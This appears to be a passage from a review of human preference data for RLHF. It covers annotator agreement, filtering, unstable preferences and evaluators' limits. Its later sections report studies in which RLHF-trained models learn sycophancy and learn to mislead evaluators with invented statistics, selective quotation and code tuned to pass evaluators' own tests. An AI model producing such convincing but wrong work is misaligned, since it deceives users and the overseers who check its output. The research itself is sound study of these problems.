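Squaring the distance between two judgements gives large disagreements much more weight than small ones. Judgements of −3 and +3 are six points apart and contribute 36, while −1 and +1 are two points apart and contribute 4. The result uses the same scale as ordinary kappa.

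The 0.89 was calculated from the judgements left after filtering, and the filter removes disagreement by design. As an extreme case, suppose three annotators pick verdicts at random without reading anything. Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 span no more than two points and survive the filter. Their average squared distance is 1.47, against 8.6 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.47/8.6 = 0.83, which would look like strong agreement.

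Real annotators agree far more than people clicking at random would. HelpSteer2-Preference, which used the same scale, reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw judgements, 0.843 after removing outliers and samples with a wide spread, and 0.878 after also removing samples that rounded to 0. The two-point limit on spread removed only 10% of samples, whereas it would have removed 72% if three people had clicked at random. That 10% and the raw kappa of 0.489 are better evidence of the annotators' care than the final kappa is. Wang and colleagues credit HelpSteer3-Preference's kappa of 0.89 to recruitment, quality control and filtering together, but the random case suggests that filtering alone could produce most of it.

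### What the reward models gained

To test HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on it and measured how often the models scored the better of two answers higher. They used RM-Bench, in which the worse answer often differs only by a small planted error, and JudgeBench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. The best results from models that only output a score were 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, compared with 70.1% and 64.3% for the best reward models in the papers that introduced the two tests. Generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, reached 84.2% and 75.1%, or 85.5% and 78.6% when 32 attempts were averaged. However, even a single attempt takes more than 100 times as much computation as a model that only outputs a score, which makes generative models much less practical for RLHF.

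The 82.4% and the 73.7% belong to different models, and Wang and colleagues trained neither on the whole dataset:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual only | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3, all but multilingual | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3, everything | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |

All four models in the table started from the same version of Meta's Llama, which was newer than the models the earlier record holders started from. With the starting model held constant, the new data raised the best score on each test by about five points. The complete dataset, more than four times the size of its predecessor, added only 1.2 points on one test and 0.3 on the other.

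The reward model trained on multilingual data did best on RM-Bench, even though RM-Bench is in English, apparently because style affected its judgments less. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. But the English model did much better when Wang and colleagues used the two reward models to train a chatbot. On Arena Hard, where another language model picks the winner, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to only 69.8 with the multilingual one. The comparison is not quite fair, since the English run was several times longer and AI judges tend to favor long answers. Still, a developer who chose between the two by their RM-Bench scores would have ended up with the weaker chatbot on Arena Hard.

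### Two vendors, two habits of judgement

Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near −2 and +2, while the verdicts of Translated's annotators clustered around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to choose firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, while the general and science prompts came from the more recent WildChat.

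| Data | Vendor | Prompts | Typical verdict | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat | Firm | 2.04 |
| Science and mathematics | Scale AI | WildChat | Firm | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Firm | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Hedged | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT | Hedged | 1.72 |

Neither explanation fits every row. The code prompts came from ShareGPT, yet annotators gave firm verdicts on them, while Scale AI's annotators hedged on HelpSteer2-Preference. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or code may be easier to judge firmly. Giving both vendors the same few hundred samples would help settle the question.

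The difference affects training because Wang and colleagues multiply the loss for each sample by the strength of the preference. A sample labelled 2 counts twice as much as one labelled 1. If one vendor teaches its annotators to say "better" where another would say "slightly better", the first vendor's annotators have more influence over the reward model, even if both groups prefer the same answers.

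### Is disagreement noise or information?

Supporters of filtering argue that people misread prompts, overlook errors and click carelessly, and that a reward model trained on their mistakes will repeat them. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) defend the opposing view that many disagreements are real differences in taste or values, which developers should not delete. They distinguish annotation errors, which better training and clearer instructions can reduce, from "human label variation", which arises because the task is ambiguous or people differ. They argue that developers should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), whether or not it improves the model. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest following the example of courts, which issue a single ruling but record dissenting opinions.

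Most of the evidence for this view comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), whose team included three people who had worked on HelpSteer2. The paper examined HelpSteer2's judgements from before filtering, and those in MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair. Annotators preferred different answers, at least one of them strongly, on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref.

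The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and assigned each one or more causes. Response length was the most common, at 44% in HelpSteer2 and 38% in MultiPref. For example, when a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Formatting and ambiguous prompts each contributed to between 20% and 32% of cases. Errors in the responses contributed to 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 14% of the MultiPref ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste.

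Their method makes that conclusion likely from the start, because none of their ten categories covers inattentive annotators. If an annotator carelessly picks the long answer about necklaces, a researcher will see opposite verdicts on a long and a short answer, and will probably attribute the disagreement to length. Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but the category they rely on covers faults in the responses, which annotators may have missed or weighed differently. The study does show that a reasonable person could have taken either side in most cases, but not how many annotators had a reason for their choice.

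Whether filtering is justified also depends on what the dataset is for. HelpSteer3's annotators were applying NVIDIA's instructions, under which length should rarely matter. By those instructions, an annotator who marks down a good answer for being long has made a mistake, even if the dislike is sincere. Filtering is easier to defend for such data than for a dataset meant to record what the public wants. It becomes a problem when a developer presents data collected under such instructions as a record of public preferences.

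### Does filtering improve the model?

Wang and colleagues tested their filter on HelpSteer2-Preference. The reward model trained on filtered data scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when they put back the 10% of samples with a wide spread of judgements, and to 92.3% when they also used every judgement instead of the closest three. The full filter therefore improved the score by only 1.4 points.

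RewardBench is a lenient test of filtering, though, because each of its pairs has one official winner and a reward model is not penalized for confident predictions where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues used a test that could penalize them. They trained reward models on either the majority's choice or every annotator's choice, then compared the models' predictions with all the annotators' choices on 500 new pairs each from HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry models barely changed (68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2, and 66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref).

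Both versions were poor at predicting when people would disagree. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model could pick out the divisive pair of answers from one divisive pair and one non-divisive pair. Guessing would succeed half the time, and the ordinary models scored between 44% and 49%. A model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, trained on all the judgements, reached 58% on HelpSteer2 and 62% on MultiPref without losing accuracy. This modest success requires the judgements that a filter throws away.

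Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxic output by about 53% more than using the majority vote. Some of this difference may come from having more training examples, because the 5,475 toxicity ratings covered only 1,761 responses, so a majority vote leaves about a third as many. Participants also rated responses one at a time, on a subject where opinions differ more than they do about most chatbot answers.

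Developers can also filter out careless annotators without removing people just because they disagree with others. *HelpSteer2* removed some annotators entirely for such disagreement, which excludes people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead infers how attentive each user is from their choices between models known to differ in quality, so the check does not depend on other annotators. Training on data from the most attentive 80% of users raised average reward scores by over 10%, despite the smaller dataset. A user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would still fail the check.

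Other approaches keep every annotator but give more weight to the reliable ones. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 annotators during training, and reports better chatbots than with standard DPO. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also proposes giving less weight to inconsistent annotators, and keeping uncertainty about unreliable data separate from genuine disagreement between people.

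All of these methods require a record of which annotator made each judgement. Developers can't recover the individual judgements from a filtered label, so the most useful thing a dataset's publisher can do is release them and let each developer choose a filter. NVIDIA has since done this for HelpSteer2.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Every method so far assumes that people make the judgements. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33–46% had used a language model. The study was small, and chatbots save much more time on writing than on comparisons, which take one click. Annotators therefore have less reason to cheat on comparisons, but there is also no text to examine if they do.

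Both vendors took measures to enforce NVIDIA's ban on AI tools, but compliance is hard to check from the data. The written reasons help a little, since a vendor can look for telltale AI phrasing in them, but a chatbot can write reasons too.

The filter does not protect against annotators who use chatbots, and could make things worse. Two annotators who paste the same pair into the same chatbot will usually get the same verdict, so they will agree more often than two honest readers would. If three of five annotators do this, the filter can keep their judgements and discard the two honest ones as outliers. Weighted kappa would then rise even though less of the data reflected human judgement. A better check would be to include pairs that popular chatbots are known to judge wrongly and look for annotators who make the same mistakes.

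## Repeated questions: do annotators hold stable preferences?

Developers who want to remove mistakes but keep differences of taste can tell the two apart by asking the same person the same question twice, since only mistakes make people contradict themselves. When annotators agree with each other 73% of the time, they would also match their own earlier answers only 73% of the time if mistakes caused all the disagreement, and every time if differences of taste did.

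Preference datasets rarely contain repeated questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets for people who had judged the same or similar content more than once. In the first, PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100 during their own conversations. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings express no real preference, and that developers should check for this before debating how to combine everyone's views.

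### Answering without an opinion

The argument comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were barely correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Answers change a lot when a survey offers "I don't know". Political scientists have long disputed how much of the instability comes from the respondents and how much from vague questions.

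The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people would choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. People also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. A constructed preference carries some information, since it reflects something the person cares about, but a different consideration may come to mind on another day or with another wording.

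Annotators with stable preferences can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. When asked which answer is more helpful, one may look for information, another for emotional support, and a third for advice they can act on. A developer may then mistake the effect of an unclear instruction for a clash of values.

Ghafouri and colleagues are concerned that RLHF data may resemble Converse's surveys when it records judgements about politics, harm or emotional support, where annotators may never have considered the question before. They expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better. Choosing between two concrete answers is also often easier than stating a view on policy.

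### Four kinds of answer

They sort annotators' answers into four categories and suggest a treatment for each:

| Category | Meaning | Check | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Repeat the item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot | Repeat the request in other words | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
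| Measurement artifact | The annotator misreads the task, rushes or follows the screen order | Swap the order of the answers | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | Passes most checks | Train on it |

Consistency checks cannot detect that annotators interpret a criterion differently. Someone who thinks "helpful" means informative will pick the more informative answer every time the question is repeated, whichever answer is shown first. Developers have to find such differences by interviewing annotators about how they reached their judgements, or by looking for items on which otherwise similar people from different groups give different answers.

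The categories are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. They distinguish the two by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

### "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They counted two ratings by the same person as conflicting if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ratings conflicted in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

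The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. An appendix uses the same similarity threshold but counts 24,138 conflicts among 43,933 pairs, or 54.9%. The main results also give an average gap of 23.7 points across all pairs. If only a fifth of the pairs differed by 15 points or more, the average gap within that fifth would have to be nearly 60 points. The appendix count may include different chatbots' answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

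The stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in which one person gave conflicting scores to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. The scores differed by 35 points on average. In the most extreme case, someone wrote "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the person rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another person scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 one time and 15 another.

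Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case of constructed preference, a person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. In one of the artifacts, a person gave scores of 91 and 50 to a chatbot that merely repeated the user's words.

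All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up as non-attitudes. This follows almost directly from how Ghafouri and colleagues coded them, because one coding question was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they had decided that for greetings the answer was no. They nevertheless cite the pattern as a sign that their categories capture something real. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases can't show how often people score an identical exchange the same way.

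Critics might attribute the inconsistencies to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that they persist among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and that they vary with content and wording. This reply is weak for the PRISM cases, because the largest group consists of greetings with suitable replies, which are about as clear-cut as items can be. Under their coding rules, a rating also counts as careless mainly when someone gives a high score to an obvious failure, so a careless 10 for a good reply to a greeting is classed as a non-attitude.

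The "Hello" scores may also depend on what each answer was compared with. PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side, so a plain greeting could score 10 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a worse one. RLHF usually relies on comparisons, which can stay the same even when scores change. Someone who is generous one day and strict the next may shift every score by 20 points and still prefer the same answer in every pair.

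### One request in two wordings

PluriHarms annotators rated users' requests without seeing any answers, so this dataset resembles RLHF data even less. None of them rated the same prompt twice either. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of similar prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. In one pair, the second prompt asks for a more graphic description of animal cruelty than the first.

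About 106 of the 240 conflicts are cases in which someone rated the worse prompt as more harmful by over 15 points, which is what Ghafouri and colleagues expected a careful person to do. Without those cases, the conflict rate falls from 36% to about 20%. In a stricter count, they found 78 serious inconsistencies (11.6%). In 31 of these, a person rated the milder prompt as clearly more harmful. The other 47 are gaps of more than 30 points between prompts that one researcher had judged equivalent:

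| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | People more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

In the most striking example, one person rated one wording of the reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings also differ by 15 points, which suggests many annotators saw a real difference. The wording they rated as more harmful is a request to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about maximising power output.

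The app prompts are better evidence of instability. Their average scores are nearly equal, but a fifth of people gave the two wordings very different scores, some higher for one and some for the other. But one prompt rules out exploiting the flaws while the other asks for detailed steps, and people could reasonably differ over which matters more. A follow-up survey of 15 people found a statistically clear wording effect in one of two pairs.

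### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that unstable answers push the training signal in one direction as well as adding noise to it. Random noise alone would mostly weaken the signal. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

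These figures don't come from repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated

inconsistency = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (variance expected if the same number of that person's scores were drawn at random)

Li and colleagues read a low ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance as a sign of stable preferences, and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But they deliberately chose prompts that range from harmless to plainly harmful, so an annotator's scores can vary within a theme because the prompts differ in severity. If two themes each have as many mild prompts as severe ones, an annotator who gives every mild prompt 10 and every severe prompt 90 has the same variance within each theme as overall, so the ratio is 1. An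 annotator who ignores severity, and gives everything in one theme 90 and everything in the other 30, has a ratio of 0. The measure therefore rates the annotator who ignored severity as more consistent than the one who responded to it.

This could also explain the 13-point gap. An annotator who thinks any mention of self-harm or children is dangerous will tend to have a lower ratio and a higher average rating than one who distinguishes a worried question from a dangerous request, even if both are equally stable.

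The claim that filtering changes verdicts has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. The published figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Any split of the annotators would flip some close verdicts, and the paper doesn't include a count for a random split.

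Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for traits that would let a developer screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation among 97 annotators. So a developer cannot find consistent annotators by recruiting a particular kind of person, at least if the ratio measures consistency. Traits are weakly related to the ratings themselves. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, while men, liberals and more educated people rated them as less harmful, but such traits accounted for only about 2% of the variation.

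Some researchers would answer that better noise models can account for all this, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They think a developer can reasonably treat picking A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A. But they object that one noise model would treat an annotator with no opinion the same as an annotator swayed by wording, although the two need different remedies.

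That seems right for wording effects, since a reward model can learn to reward the wording. It is less convincing for non-attitudes, because existing models allow for annotators who choose at random. The claim that the errors lean towards leniency would be a stronger objection, but it depends on the doubtful ratio.

No one has shown that filtering annotators by this kind of consistency produces a better reward model or chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question.

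### Repeating actual comparisons

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to RLHF practice. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). The rate was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

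An annotator who departs from their usual preference one time in five would agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time. Two such annotators with identical tastes would agree with each other at the same rate. That rate is within the 63% to 77% range that Casper and colleagues found in early projects, so much of the disagreement in such data could come from individuals' inconsistency rather than from differences between people.

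The sample is too small to settle this. The margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also counted as a change. The subject may also be unusually hard, since people had to decide how much they liked a chatbot using what it knew about them.

Asking annotators to explain their choices can't reliably replace asking them the same question twice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a 2026 experiment on "choice blindness", 50 people compared AI-written texts, and the researchers secretly swapped some of their choices before asking for reasons. Some people justified the answer they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they seemed to remember it in some form. Even participants who later described the swapping had missed most of the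 swaps. The short explanations that NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3-Preference therefore don't guarantee that annotators had a preference before they were asked.

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests a check that needs no repeated questions: an annotator who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The paper only develops the theory. The check would be slow to identify careless annotators, because someone choosing at random would pass it on 75% of sets of three answers. Only two of the eight possible combinations of choices are circular. The check also wouldn't work on OpenAI's rankings, because a ranking cannot contain a circular preference.

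### What the checks would cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers concerned about expense can repeat a small sample of questions and still get useful results. They describe three levels of checking. The cheapest repeats 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, five annotators each make 2,000 judgements at $0.50 per judgement, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Adding reworded questions brings the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with delayed repeats and interviews adds at least 50%.

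The example works because each annotator makes so many judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, but the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference averaged only about 20 to 30 judgements each, so the same check would add 50% to 100% to their work. Even with 20 repeats, someone whose true self-agreement is 70% could easily score from 50% to 90%. For a large team of occasional annotators, repeats are better suited to measuring the stability of the whole dataset, or of one type of question, than to deciding whom to dismiss.

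### Does the format change the answer?

If people form preferences while answering, the format of the question should affect their judgments. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early dataset. Each student judged the same material on two separate occasions, once by rating single answers from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two answers or declaring no preference. Two students judged each item.

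The researchers turned each student's ratings into choices and compared them with the choices the same student had made directly. The two sets matched 60% of the time, while direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time. The difference is larger in weighted kappa, which treats "no preference" as halfway between the two options. Kappa was 0.50 for the same student in two formats and 0.40 for two students in one format. Outright reversals were uncommon, since most mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats.

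The students didn't agree more when comparing than when rating. Weighted kappa was 0.43 for graded choices and 0.48 for ratings. Shah and colleagues had found a modest advantage for comparisons on their two most subjective tasks, so the case for comparisons seems weakest on the material that RLHF mostly uses.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also asked whether some items are ambiguous regardless of how people judge them. They marked the items on which two students strongly disagreed in each format, and the two sets overlapped by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used language models as annotators, the models' disagreements overlapped with the students' by less than 0.07. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the items.

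The design can't fully support that conclusion. With only two students per item, strong disagreement is partly due to chance, so the sets would overlap imperfectly even if some items were harder than others. More importantly, no student repeated a task in the same format. If students comparing the same answers twice would have agreed with themselves only 68% of the time, most of the mismatch between formats could be ordinary inconsistency. A third round repeating one of the two formats would separate the effect of format from that inconsistency.

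### Annotators under strain

An annotator's judgement might also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide may start to favour answers that comfort the user immediately and delay practical advice. Chatbots trained on their choices would then give such answers, especially to distressed users.

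They illustrate the possible effect with a simple formula. If annotators make a share f of their judgements under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 in favour of the comforting answer. In the Bradley-Terry model that is a score gap of 0.12, but training can magnify it. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

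As with any shared bias, hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also correlate the annotators' judgements, so the dataset would contain less information than the same number of independent judgements. For example, if 1,000 annotators each make one judgement, in five groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

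All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data from annotators, and the evidence of psychological strain that they cite comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling. They make five predictions, but testing the most direct one, that the preference for comforting answers grows with exposure, requires records that only companies hold.

They have planned a pilot study but report no results from it. It would give 200 prompts to versions of Tülu 3, an open chatbot, from three stages of its training, to see whether their measures of emotional style work. It would not test whether strain affects annotators. Tülu 3 would be a poor choice for that test because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged its newly generated comparisons.

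Repeated questions could directly test whether distress makes annotators favour comforting answers, provided that the annotator's condition changes between them. Someone under constant strain might give the same answer twice and appear to have stable preferences. A developer could show annotators the same pair once after a block of ordinary prompts and once after a block of distressing ones, and check whether they choose the comforting answer more often after the distressing ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments would need ethical review because they could harm participants.

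## Judging answers that are too hard for the annotator

An annotator can be consistent, work in good conditions, and still misjudge an answer because its error is too hard to find. Casper and colleagues list this difficulty among the fundamental problems of RLHF, relying mainly on two experiments from 2022.

### Two early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave annotators unlimited time to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of passages about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. Another annotator had planted a hard-to-spot flaw in some of the summaries. Annotators working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time.

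Casper and colleagues describe this as people missing over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. But the 27% comes from summaries that people wrote to mislead, so it probably overstates how often annotators miss ordinary mistakes. It may better reflect how often they miss errors once training has selected for ones that people overlook. The instructions also told annotators to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so they may not have read all of it, even with unlimited time.

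In the second experiment, 47 people, mostly students, attempted five programming tasks that involved security, and 33 of them could use OpenAI's Codex model (*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). On four of the five tasks, people with the assistant wrote secure code less often. For example, 36% of them wrote a database function that an attacker could hijack by typing commands into a form, compared with 7% of people without the assistant. People with the assistant also rated their code as more secure on average. On a task about restricting access to files, people whose code was insecure trusted the assistant far more than people whose code was secure (4.0 against 1.5).

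This is only indirect evidence about annotators, because the participants were writing code rather than judging it. The groups were also small, and across all five tasks the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites another experiment in which AI suggestions led to only 10% more security bugs in C code. Perry and colleagues' own C task gave mixed results too.

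### Confident errors and agreeable ones

When checking facts takes effort, people rely on how an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing chatbots to answer with either authority or caution. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious answers contained fewer.

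A separate group scored the same answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. In an earlier test, they found that a refusal lowered an answer's overall score much more than a factual error did. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalize refusals more than factual errors.

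People can also prefer a well-written falsehood to a correction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and paired an answer agreeing with each one with an answer explaining why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. None of them was the user who supposedly held the belief, so they made these mistakes because they were persuaded, not because they were flattered.

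Sharma and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer, which made these answers unusually persuasive. The experiment is therefore a severe test, although RLHF similarly searches for answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the truthful answer gave no explanation. Even when the truthful answer gave a full explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

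Training on comparisons is not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Before post-training, the models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version after post-training did. Post-training involves more than comparisons, though, and Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

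### Training a model to convince

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at getting people to accept its errors, which none of the experiments above shows. They trained models with RLHF on two tasks with known answers and asked people to judge the models' work from before and after training.

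In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers through Upwork as evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

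The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. One came from people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. No large collection of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, but evaluators approved more of the answers:

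| | Questions, rewarded by similar judgements | Questions, rewarded by Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first column, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If the share of correct answers had stayed the same, about 11 of the 15.6 extra points of error would have come from accepting wrong answers and the other 5 from rejecting right ones. Some of those 5 points may be due to the scoring, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection. By the same calculation, the whole increase for the programs came from evaluators accepting bad ones.

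Evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the results. A few gullible people didn't cause the change either, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained.

The trained models' wrong answers were harder to catch. The untrained question-answering model sometimes argued for one option and then defended the other, which evaluators noticed. The trained one supported a single line of argument with invented statistics or selective quotation. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow it and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote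 but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests and had an error that evaluators could easily find.

### Why training favours looking right

The incentive is easy to write down. If a model is right a share a of the time, and people approve right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

approval = a × t + (1 − a) × f

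Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Overall approval is then 60%. If the model were right 60% of the time, approval would rise to 64%. If it stayed right half the time but its wrong answers became convincing enough to win approval 70% of the time, approval would rise to 75%.

Once that has happened, improving accuracy also raises approval by less. A ten-point increase in accuracy raises approval by ten points multiplied by the gap between t and f. That gap was 40 percentage points and is now 10, so the same improvement adds one point of approval instead of four. If people could not tell right answers from wrong ones at all, improving accuracy would not raise approval.

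Checking keeps f low, but it takes time. When an annotator doesn't have enough time to check, f depends on the answer's confidence, fluency and lack of familiar mistakes. Reinforcement learning then improves whichever of these is easiest to improve, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

### How far the experiment reaches

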